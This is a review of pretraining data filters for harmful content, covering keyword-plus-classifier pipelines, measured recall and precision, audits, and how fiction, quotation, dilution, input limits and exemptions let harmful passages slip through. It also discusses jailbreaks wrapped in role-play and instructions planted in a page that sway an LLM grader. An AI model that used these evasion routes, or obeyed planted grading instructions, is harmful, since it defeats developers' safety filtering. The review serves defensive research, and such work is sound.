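It is unclear how strictly developers will filter in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filters which help small models may become unnecessary when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear relation between computing power and the best share of pages to keep, though their models were small. If developers relaxed their thresholds, fewer pages would depend on their style to pass the filter.

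### Stories and educational value

Style affects these scores, sometimes by enough to reverse a decision. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz made pages more like an encyclopaedia, and fiction would usually make a page less like one. Text gets the higher grades under the FineWeb-Edu prompt if it resembles a textbook or tutorial. A scene with dialogue and description rarely does, even if a character explains something correctly. Rewriting a plain explanation as a story would therefore probably lower its FineWeb-Edu score.

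Some indirect evidence supports this. Penedo and colleagues compared the topics in FineWeb with those in FineWeb-Edu and found that the classifier had reduced the share of "Entertainment, Film, Theater" and increased that of education and history. Much of the entertainment group is probably reviews and news, so the comparison is only weak evidence about stories themselves. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's domain test, pages about books and literature scored considerably higher after the encyclopaedic rewriting. About three quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median of the originals, which suggests that their original style had lowered their scores.

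Scores from DCLM's classifier are harder to predict. Its training examples of good text include informal explanations by Reddit users, so a conversational tone may lower a page's score less than it does with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. None of these studies compared the same passage with and without a fictional frame.

They also did not use harmful text, and neither classifier has a criterion for harm. The FineWeb-Edu prompt does not include safety, or even accuracy, in its scoring criteria. A technical account of a dangerous procedure might lose points for being too advanced for schoolchildren, but it would lose none for the danger. A clear, simple account might score well without any frame, and putting a story around it could then only lower its chance of passing.

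## Filters that look for harmful content

Of the rules and classifiers described so far, only word lists are designed to find dangerous text. To go beyond word lists, developers need a filter trained on labelled examples. Research teams published at least four such filters in 2025, and three of the teams also trained language models on the filtered text to see what changed. Each team labelled different things as harmful, which affects both what its filter catches and how removing that text changes a model.

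### Keywords first, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a language model that knows little about biological weapons. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to dangerous knowledge but safe enough to publish. An existing test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about such facts. Its creators also collected 24,453 research papers that contain proxy knowledge, including papers on which the questions are based, and 66,360 papers on general biology. These two collections supplied most of the labels.

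Almost every labelled document was a research paper, so a classifier trained on them might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore used one language model to rewrite the proxy papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, but not as fiction, and a larger one to label about 75,000 web pages. These and some other additions brought the training set to 198,184 documents.

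The pipeline begins with a keyword list. A language model extracted technical terms from the proxy papers, and the team kept 6,178 terms concentrated in those papers. Some are fairly general, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Documents containing two or more of the terms go on to a classifier. The rest stay in the corpus without further checks. They made up 92 percent of documents in the main training phase and 91 percent in the final phase.

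The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small language model that can process 8,192 tokens at once. The program splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. A short passage in a long text therefore affects the result more than it would in fastText's average. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so a chunk that the classifier scored as nearly 99 percent likely to be harmless could still trigger removal. At this setting, the two stages together removed 5 percent of the documents in the final phase. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2 percent.

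Most documents that match the keyword list are probably harmless. The list matched 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would have removed only 0.94 percent. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, about one matching document in nine is on the subject. The list is still useful because the classifier does not have to process the roughly nine tenths of the corpus that do not match. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

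### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50-billion-token mix with more research papers and question-and-answer data. They filtered the data for each phase either with the keyword list alone, removing every document that matched, or with both filtering stages.

| Filter on web text | Filter on final mix | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
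|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Both stages | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions of WMDP-Bio. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so for the multiple-choice version the team dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the version with hidden options, the model never sees the four answers together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice.

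Every filtered model scored close to chance when the options were hidden, but 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because the models could still rule out unlikely options. The filtered models lost little general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects including virology and biology, fell by less than two points in every case and hardly at all when the classifier checked the final mix.

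The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the proxy papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned no proxy knowledge from those articles.

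This protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training can probably run many thousands, though good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost over $200,000 to make. The filter also does not prevent a model from understanding the subject. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper before each question. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, resisted an attack that used both further training and supplied abstracts.

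The labels and the test questions also come partly from the same papers, so the filter was well suited to removing the knowledge the test measures. It might do less well on dangerous knowledge that appears mainly in other kinds of text.

### What Anthropic's 33 percent measures

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to build Anthropic's filter for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The model answered ordinary science questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones.

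The most accurate method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to flag violations. Its F1 score was 0.96, but running it on a whole corpus would have been too expensive. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Another method used two language models, one trained on harmful text. If that model predicts a document much better than the other does, the document probably contains similar material. The researchers also tried fastText and a list of names associated with weapons.

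They used the small fine-tuned model to give every document in the corpus a score, removed those above a threshold, and trained new models on what remained. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This is the result reported as a 33 percent reduction. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the calculation counts only accuracy above that level:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.33

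The filter thus removed a third of the model's already small advantage over guessing, or about 3 correct answers per 100 questions. The post gives a margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy figure. If both figures were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be 25 or 41 percent. This does not mean that the filter found a third of the harmful documents or made the model a third less dangerous, because a few remaining documents might teach most of the facts, and some of the accuracy above 25 percent may come from picking likely-looking answers.

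By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 35 to 50 percent of the models' above-chance score on multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. The comparison is loose because the models, subjects and questions differ, but it shows that such a percentage depends heavily on the form of the test.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy. They also tested a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison, but models trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the documents they had generated for testing, and that a written prompt may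 define harm too crudely. A high F1 score on the generated documents did not predict which filter would work best on a corpus.

### Scoring harm in general

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a filter for many kinds of harm. They prompted a version of GPT-4 to grade web pages from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5. Mild swearing scores 1, unqualified medical or financial advice scores 2, and moderate violence or a brief mention of weapons or self-harm scores 3. Slurs or detailed references to crime score 4. Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts and personal information published without consent score 5.

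The paper's abstract describes a classifier trained on 10,000 of these labels. An appendix lists a larger training mixture, with 30,000 web pages and 9,000 toxic examples from other collections. The classifier is an embedding model that scores each document in 512-token chunks and keeps the highest score. For their own corpus, Maini and colleagues also graded each document with Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, using the same prompt, and kept the higher of the two scores. The table shows how many harmful pages in a test sample each method found, taking GPT-4's grades as correct.

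| Method | Recall, pages graded 1 or more | Recall, pages graded 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 26% |
| Embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 95% | 75% |

The profanity checker comes from the pipeline for the Pile, an older corpus. Meta built Llama Guard to screen conversations with AI assistants, so its poor result on web pages is not surprising. The 75 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 151 pages and because the paper's detailed breakdown of the predictions implies 87 percent.

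At the lowest threshold, the combined method had high recall but also many false positives. According to that breakdown, it gave a score of at least 1 to 671 of the 2,548 pages that GPT-4 graded as completely safe. Its precision at this threshold was 39 percent, and it would have removed 37 percent of the sample.

A filter that scores each document by its highest-scoring chunk is more likely to wrongly remove long documents, such as books and court records, than short posts. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18 percent of harmless documents that have 20 chunks.

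Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to see whether removing harmful text makes a model safer. They gave each model the usual safety training, then trained it on mathematics problems and tested how often it complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for one pretrained only on pages scored 0. They suspect that a model which has never encountered harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They got better results by rewriting such text with explanations and context.

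This seems to conflict with the results for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the teams tried to suppress different things. Answering a question about virology takes specific facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model can't learn them if a filter removes those documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no rare knowledge, so a model can do either without having read many examples. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by filtering for both kinds of harm in the same model.

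Grades like Maini and colleagues' also combine what a page is about with whether it encourages harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, labelling pages that discuss a harmful subject "topical" and pages that promote the harm "toxic". A report on a suicide prevention programme would be topical, and a post urging readers to hurt themselves would be toxic. A developer could then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

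That policy works better for hate speech and self-harm than for weapons. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove are research articles that don't promote weapons, so a filter that kept pages merely discussing a harmful topic would presumably keep them.

### How the recall of two stages combines

If a filter has two stages and removes only documents that both of them flag, its recall is the product of theirs:

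R = r₁ × r₂

If the keyword list flags 95 percent of harmful documents and the classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful documents it receives, their combined recall is R = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Out of 1,000 harmful documents, 950 reach the classifier, which removes 855. The other 145 stay in the corpus, 50 because the keyword list missed them and 95 because the classifier did. The 0.90 must be the classifier's recall on harmful documents that the keyword list has flagged, which may differ from its recall on all harmful documents.

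A two-stage filter can never catch more harmful documents than its keyword list catches alone. O'Brien and colleagues measured their list's recall, but its recall on ordinary web pages is unknown. They report 98.02 percent for a test set of research papers and rewritten papers, and 98.21 percent after adding web pages. They took those web pages from documents the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. If the list caught all 1,027 harmful web pages in the larger test set and 98.02 percent of the 9,782 other harmful documents, its overall recall would be 98.21 percent, which matches the published figure.

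Maini and colleagues combined their two models the other way, flagging a document if either model gave it a high score. This raises recall, because a harmful document gets through only if both models miss it. If the misses were independent, the result would be

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

With the recalls of 77 and 89 percent from the table, the formula gives a combined recall of 98 percent. The measured figure was 95 percent, so the models tended to miss the same documents. A developer who adds a second filter should expect a smaller gain than the formula predicts, especially if both filters learned from similar labels.

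Removing a document only when both stages flag it causes fewer mistaken removals than removing it when either one does. O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for the recall lost in their two-stage design by setting the classifier's threshold very low.

### An audit of flagged documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later ran the *Safety Pretraining* classifier on a much larger corpus, a sample of 500 billion tokens from the Dolma 3 mix. They needed to find harmful documents so that they could insert comments reflecting an assistant's values. They treated documents that scored 3 or more as harmful, and these made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. They also checked some of the documents the classifier flagged.

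In the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. It confirmed only 2.7 percent, or about 26 documents, as severe. It graded 61 percent as benign (0 or 1) and the rest in between. The benign documents included source code, search-engine spam, pages with keywords about piracy, chemical safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. Ownership records often contain names and addresses, which may explain their high scores, since disclosing personal information scored a 5 under the original grading prompt.

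The audit compares one model's grades with another's, and a stricter grader might have confirmed more of the highest scores. Even so, disagreement this large suggests that many of them were wrong. The test results in *Safety Pretraining* would not have led users to expect this. One reason for the difference may be that severe documents are rarer in Dolma 3, which had already passed other filters, so mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier flags.

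Minder and colleagues also checked 1,000 documents that the classifier had scored 3 or 4 and found that only three were severe. They note that the audit provides almost no information about recall because it did not cover documents scored below 3.

Auditing only the documents a classifier flags can measure its precision but not its recall. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 documents, and auditors confirm that 27 of them are severe. Its precision is 2.7 percent. Its recall is 90 percent (27 of 30) if the 99,000 unflagged documents contain 3 severe ones, but only 10 percent (27 of 270) if they contain 243.

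A random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents would contain two or three severe ones in the bad case and probably none in the good case, so reliably telling the cases apart would require a sample of many thousands. A language model can grade that many at moderate cost, but if it wrongly labeled even 1 in 400 harmless documents severe, its grades would show about as many misses in the good case as actually exist in the bad case.

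One of the checks at Anthropic has the same limitation, because Chen and colleagues read only samples of text that their filter had flagged. They found that this text matched the harmful information they wanted to remove.

### What developers disclose

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data by mid-2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. In those statements, none of the companies explained precisely what its filter removed, how the filter worked, how much text it affected or how the company judged its success.

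Chen and colleagues' August 2025 post gives more detail than those statements. It describes the classifiers, gives the chosen threshold and reports the effect on several tests. It omits the share of documents removed and describes the main model's size only as "medium". It presents the work as an experiment and does not name any released model trained on the filtered data.

Figures about a finished model's behaviour cannot fill such gaps. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. A refusal rate does not show what was in the corpus, because safety training can make a model refuse a request even if it learned the answer in pretraining. This matters particularly for open-weight models, which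 anyone can download and modify. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards based on safety training, making any dangerous knowledge from pretraining available.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A complete keyword list or a copy of the classifier would help someone write text that the filter misses, and a collection of everything it removed would make hazardous documents easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed text for safety reasons. Summary figures raise much less concern. A developer could publish the share of documents removed, the precision and recall on a described test set, and the change in a model's knowledge without revealing how to get any particular document past the filter.

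## Why fiction, quotation and nesting can lower a filter's score

A frame could help a harmful passage past a filter in four ways. The harmless text around the passage may dilute its effect on the document's score. The passage may lie beyond the part of the document that the filter processes. The labelling rules may exempt fiction, news or teaching material. The filter may also misclassify text that uses harmful language as text that only mentions it. No study appears to have run the same harmful passages through a pretraining filter with and without a frame, so the evidence comes from related tasks, especially the screening of requests to AI assistants.

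### Dilution in a long document

Suppose a harm filter works like fastText and averages a contribution from every word. The average is a logit z, which the program converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A passage of 120 words with a logit of +3 scores 0.95 on its own. Now put the passage into a story, so that the whole document has 3,000 words and the other 2,880 have a logit of −3. The average becomes

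z = (120 × 3 + 2,880 × (−3)) / 3,000 = −2.76

and the document scores 0.06. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the same story without the passage scores 0.05. A threshold between the two would remove a great many harmless stories whose scores happen to be slightly higher for other reasons.

| Text | Average logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | +3 | 0.95 |
| The story alone | −3 | 0.05 |
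| Passage in 600 words, the rest at −3 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Passage in 3,000 words, the rest at −3 | −2.76 | 0.06 |
| Passage in 3,000 words, the rest at −1 | −0.84 | 0.30 |

The last row could be a crime novel, whose ordinary vocabulary is closer to what the filter detects. So dilution depends on the frame's words as well as its length, and the filter could remove a violent enough story regardless of the passage it contained.

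A developer can avoid the averaging by splitting the document into 25 segments of 120 words, scoring each separately and keeping the highest score. If the passage fills one segment, the document scores 0.95. But false positives add up, as with the chunks discussed earlier. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 percent, of harmless documents of this length. The true figure would probably be lower because errors tend to fall in the same documents. For example, a filter that wrongly flags one page of a war novel is likely to flag others. The method also works less well when a segment boundary splits the passage. If half falls into each of two segments, both have an average logit of 0 and score only 0.50.

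The formula does not apply to larger classifiers, which don't take a simple average, but they also miss harmful sentences in long inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They numbered the sentences and asked three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to list the harmful ones. When the inputs contained more harmless sentences, the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones. Detection was generally most reliable near the beginning of the input, and the models recognized explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse.

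When the same models judged each sentence separately, they found 94 to 98 percent of the toxic sentences in a collection of toxic comments, but more than half of the sentences they flagged were harmless. This is a more extreme version of the trade-off in the worked example.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's inputs were lists of unrelated sentences, mostly from social media, which let them vary length without varying the subject. A real story might hide a passage better because the passage fits the plot, or less well if a page of technical instructions stands out from the dialogue around it.

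### Text beyond the input limit

FineWeb-Edu's classifier processes only the first 512 tokens of a document, or about 400 words, unless a developer splits the document into pieces. A harm filter can have the same limit. If the 120-word passage is equally likely to begin anywhere in the 3,000-word story, all of it falls within the limit about 10 percent of the time. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the chance is about 24 percent.

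Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, trained the same kind of model with both limits. Doubling the limit raised recall on toxic web pages from 79 to 81 percent and precision from 86 to 88 percent. The gain is small, presumably because the subject of most toxic pages is clear early on. Otherwise harmless stories with a short toxic passage deep inside are an exception, but they are probably too rare to affect the average much.

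A passage's position in a document matters less for the biology and general-harm filters described earlier, because they split long documents into chunks, though a passage can still be split across two chunks.

### Rules that exempt fiction, news and education

A filter may also keep framed text because its developers want it to. Mendu and colleagues recommend keeping "topical" pages, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. These include neutral accounts of extremist activity, sexual health advice, artistic nudity and tutorials on ethical hacking. When they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label a million pages from FineWeb, it labeled 10.6 percent topical and 3.9 percent toxic. A filter that removed only the toxic pages would keep almost three topical pages for every toxic page it removed.

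Technical text, like the biology papers discussed earlier, can be hazardous without promoting harm. The taxonomy lists detailed guides to financial fraud as toxic and cybersecurity awareness material as topical. It doesn't mention fiction, so a labeller has to decide how to classify a thriller that contains a detailed guide to a fraud.

In practice the exemption is unreliable even for news. Most of the pages that Mendu and colleagues' classifier wrongly marked as toxic only reported someone's hateful or violent statements. For hate and violence, its precision was 59 percent and its recall 44 percent, much worse than for sexual content. This suggests that framing does not reliably lower a score, at least when the framed text is openly hateful.

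Some teams exempt text from filtering because of its source. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) used 150 books to further train a language model. The researchers ran an automated toxicity classifier on the passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books, but not on those from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, so no toxicity score could remove a Gutenberg passage. The corpus was tiny by pretraining standards, but a large developer could make the same exception for a source it trusts.

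An exemption can apply to false claims too. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) prompts a language model to check text for factual errors, but to tolerate creative content and not count unusual story events as errors if they are plausible. Without such a rule, a fact-checking filter would reject most novels, but the rule might also let a false claim about medicine pass because a character makes it. The prompt concerns accuracy, so it is not evidence that labellers are equally lenient about dangerous instructions.

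### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Cheese is expensive" uses the word *cheese*, while "'Cheese' has six letters" mentions it. The distinction also applies to statements. Someone who writes that vaccines alter human DNA uses that claim, while someone who quotes the claim to refute it only mentions it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can distinguish hateful or false statements from replies that repeat some of the wording in order to oppose it. The table shows how often two of the models mistook one for the other.

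| Model and subject | Mention taken for use | Use taken for mention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23% | 4% |

Only the errors in the right-hand column would help harmful text past a filter. GPT-3.5 Turbo made them often, but GPT-4, the more capable model, mostly made the opposite error and treated rebuttals as the claims they rebutted. A filter that confuses use with mention therefore doesn't always help harmful text get through. If it can't recognize a quotation, it will score the quoted words as if they weren't quoted.

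Quotation marks may even make a classifier more likely to flag a text. When GPT-4 classified replies to misinformation, it wrongly marked 25 percent of those with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 10 percent of those without. The difference for hate speech was similar but rests on very few examples. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this because people tend to quote the most severe language exactly, to distance themselves from it. If that explanation is right, the severe words raise the score and the quotation marks do little to reduce it.

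Explicit disapproval had more effect. The models made fewer errors on replies with words such as "fake" and "lying" than on replies that politely corrected a claim while repeating its technical terms. A fact-check that calls a claim a lie may therefore score lower than one that explains the biology.

The researchers also tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction by giving it a definition, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of rebuttals it wrongly marked as hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. This is a clear improvement for a forum moderator, but for a pretraining filter it carries a risk that the test could not measure, because none of the hate speech in the test was disguised as a rebuttal. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content could take the form of counterspeech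 and benefit from the leniency. A filter that handles quotation well has to take framing into account, so someone can add framing to harmful text to get it past the filter.

### Evidence from filters for prompts

Jailbreaks are attempts to make an AI assistant do something its developers trained it to refuse. Research on them has repeatedly found that misleading context can defeat safeguards. Two error analyses from 2026 examine how such context defeats safety classifiers, which screen requests before an assistant answers them.

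*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that performs nearly as well as competitors more than 20 times its size. The researchers read a selection of its errors on five collections of prompts. The harmful requests it missed were mainly those wrapped in elaborate fiction or role-play, and they suggest that the length and sophistication of the story dilute the harm signal. Its false positives came mainly from trigger words, as when it marked a question about charging people for a newsletter as related to crime.

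This is the most direct evidence that fiction can hide harmful intent from a small classifier, but it is limited. Zaratiana and colleagues give examples without counts, and they did not test the same requests without the stories. They attribute the errors to dilution, but a lack of fictional prompts in the training data might also explain them. They also found that some of the labels they tested against were doubtful. For example, one dataset labels a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as harmful, though no such licence exists.

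For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had people read 1,275 difficult prompts, describe in one sentence what each user wanted, and judge whether it was harmful. The researchers then trained a language model to write such a description before judging the prompt. On two test sets, 64 and 69 percent of the model's errors were harmful prompts that it had labelled safe. Often it had described the goal given in the cover story instead of the user's real purpose. On a third set, of real conversations with an assistant, the errors were more evenly divided between missed harm and false alarms, and many were harmless requests containing words associated with harm.

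Further training that penalized wrong descriptions or rewarded accurate ones helped. For 66 to 73 percent of the errors on each test set, at least one of three models trained this way gave the right answer. No single model corrected that many, and the figure leaves out any new errors. About 30 percent of the errors remained in all three models, including many on prompts with misleading frames. The task is also hard for people. Two annotators judging the same prompt agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

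Both groups classified prompts, so their results may not carry over to web documents. A harmful prompt usually doesn't contain the information it asks for, so the user's intention may be the only sign of danger, and a story can conceal it. A web document that teaches a dangerous procedure has to contain the procedure, so a filter has more to detect. The author's intention also matters less, because a model trains on the same words regardless of why they were written.

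A fictional frame is more suspicious in a prompt to an assistant than in a web document. GLiGuard can also identify the strategy behind a prompt, and role-play is one of the eleven strategies it lists. When Zaratiana and colleagues flagged every prompt in which GLiGuard detected a strategy, its results improved on two collections of plainly harmful or adversarial requests and got worse on the other three. An assistant's developer might accept that tradeoff because a long story in front of a request is a little suspicious, whereas a long story on the web is usually ordinary fiction.

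### Language models as labellers

The large language models that grade pages or label examples for smaller classifiers handle context better than fastText does, but their grades can still depend on the wrong features. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested how four models judge texts by one criterion at a time. The criteria included offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and whether the text itself contained usable methods or steps. The intent criterion exempts quotation, criticism and neutral reporting. The criterion for usable methods applies whatever the author's attitude, so it is the closest to what a filter for hazardous knowledge needs.

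The table shows the share of unsafe texts that each model found in a public test set from OpenAI. The second column uses the set's original labels, which combine many kinds of harm.

| Model | Any harm | Offensive wording | Harmful intent | Usable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 87% | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 94% | 90% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
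| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 82% | 84% | 83% |

Of the two strongest models, one missed a third of the texts with usable methods and the other missed more than half, although both found almost everything under the combined labels. The smaller models found more of these texts, but partly because they flagged more texts overall. On a collection of social media posts, Llama and Qwen each found 99 percent of the texts with usable methods but wrongly flagged about a fifth of all posts. Under the criterion for offensive wording, all four models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language despite instructions to leave it alone.

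A story with accurate instructions and no malice should be rated safe under the criterion for intent and unsafe under the one for usable methods. Zhang and colleagues tested models on texts where these two criteria disagree, and the models got both answers right for 6 to 53 percent of them, depending on the model and the collection. Many of these texts were probably the opposite case, such as a question that expresses a wish to kill someone but contains no method. Even so, a model that combines the two criteria into one judgment of harmfulness may rate a dangerous passage as safe because its purpose is benign.

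GPT-4.1 scored each text in this study on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the labels treated as correct. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority verdict matched the formula for usable methods 98 percent of the time. Some recall figures are based on very few texts, so the differences between models are less certain than the general pattern.

A language model used as a filter may also obey a request, written in the page, to keep the page. Small classifiers can't carry out such a request. fastText only adds the request's words to its average, and a small neural classifier likewise turns the text into a number. The request might even raise the score. GLiGuard flagged a harmless marketing prompt because the prompt opened by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

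A language model used as a labeller receives its grading instructions and the page as one sequence of tokens. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions, and it may mistake a sentence on the page for part of its grading instructions. How often this would change a grade in a pretraining pipeline is unknown, and the effect of a changed grade depends on how the developer uses the grades. If the language model scores every document, one such sentence could decide whether its own page stays. If the grades are only used to train a smaller classifier, like the one Mendu and colleagues trained on about 253,000 labelled pages, one wrong grade would hardly change that classifier. The filter in *Safety Pretraining* used a language model on every document but kept the higher of its score and a small classifier's, so misleading the language model alone could not bring the combined score below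 the small classifier's.

### Vocabulary that a frame leaves in place

Most of these mechanisms work only if the filter responds to context or averages over a long text, and many filters do neither. Word lists, for example, ignore context, and a story that contains real instructions probably also contains the technical terms those instructions need.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) shows how little context can matter to a filter. The researchers ran four filters, two of them word lists, on the same English sentences from Common Crawl, and two annotators judged 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. They would have kept, for example, a reviewer's description of two fictional characters that an automated system flagged. The annotators weighed the downsides of keeping and removing each sentence,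 and the researchers had picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure would be different in a random sample. The study comes closer than most to a direct test of framing because it uses real pretraining filters on web text. But the researchers scored each sentence separately, so a warning or a story elsewhere on the page could not have affected the result.

Filters for a particular subject can use vocabulary more carefully. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter counts listed terms instead of averaging, so another 2,880 words of story would make no difference. The extra words might still affect the second-stage classifier, but its very low threshold makes a miss less likely. If its scores behaved like those in the worked example, it would remove the story, which scored 0.06. It would also remove the version without the passage if that version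 matched the list too.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an even broader filter. Its developers wanted to remove discussion of AI from a corpus, so they wrote keyword rules to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI systems. A novel about a murderous computer would match these rules as easily as an essay on the subject. The rules flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the developers accepted the many false positives because their experiment needed a corpus with almost no AI content. They consider the approach unsuitable for production models.

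Classifiers trained to recognize a subject can have the same advantage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its developers say an ideal filter would remove only the tokens that directly improve a dangerous capability, and they consider it a shortcoming that theirs removes tokens related to the subject. Filtering by subject could help against framing, though, because a fictional setting changes a passage's purpose but usually not its subject.

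This protection is weakest where the harm does not depend on special vocabulary. A story about an AI system deceiving its users can be written entirely in everyday words, and so can a false claim about a vaccine. Some dangerous procedures can also be explained in plain language, though probably with less precision. A subject filter also covers only the subjects its developers chose, so a passage about any other dangerous subject needs no fictional or nested frame to get past it. Reflection AI removed sexual and other unsuitable content and sensitive personal information from the training data for its Beam model, but left tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

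## How much unwanted text passes complete pipelines

Error rates for individual filters don't establish how much unwanted text reaches the corpus, because each filter processes only the pages that earlier stages kept. Two studies from 2026 ran unwanted text through whole pipelines. Graf and colleagues tracked comments planted in ordinary web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tracked text and code from tools built to waste AI crawlers' time or spoil their data. Both studies used public pipelines with no dedicated harm filter, only blocklists of sites and, in C4's case, a list of obscene words. Neither study put harmful passages into stories, so they provide only indirect evidence on framing. They examine what happens to a short passage inside a longer page, and whether a text's content affects what these pipelines keep.

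### Comments planted in ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues' method, HALFLIFE, estimates the three probabilities introduced at the start. To estimate the first, the chance that someone can place text on a page, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. Without posting anything on real websites, they replaced the comments in stored copies of pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

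| Step | Share that passes | Left of 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
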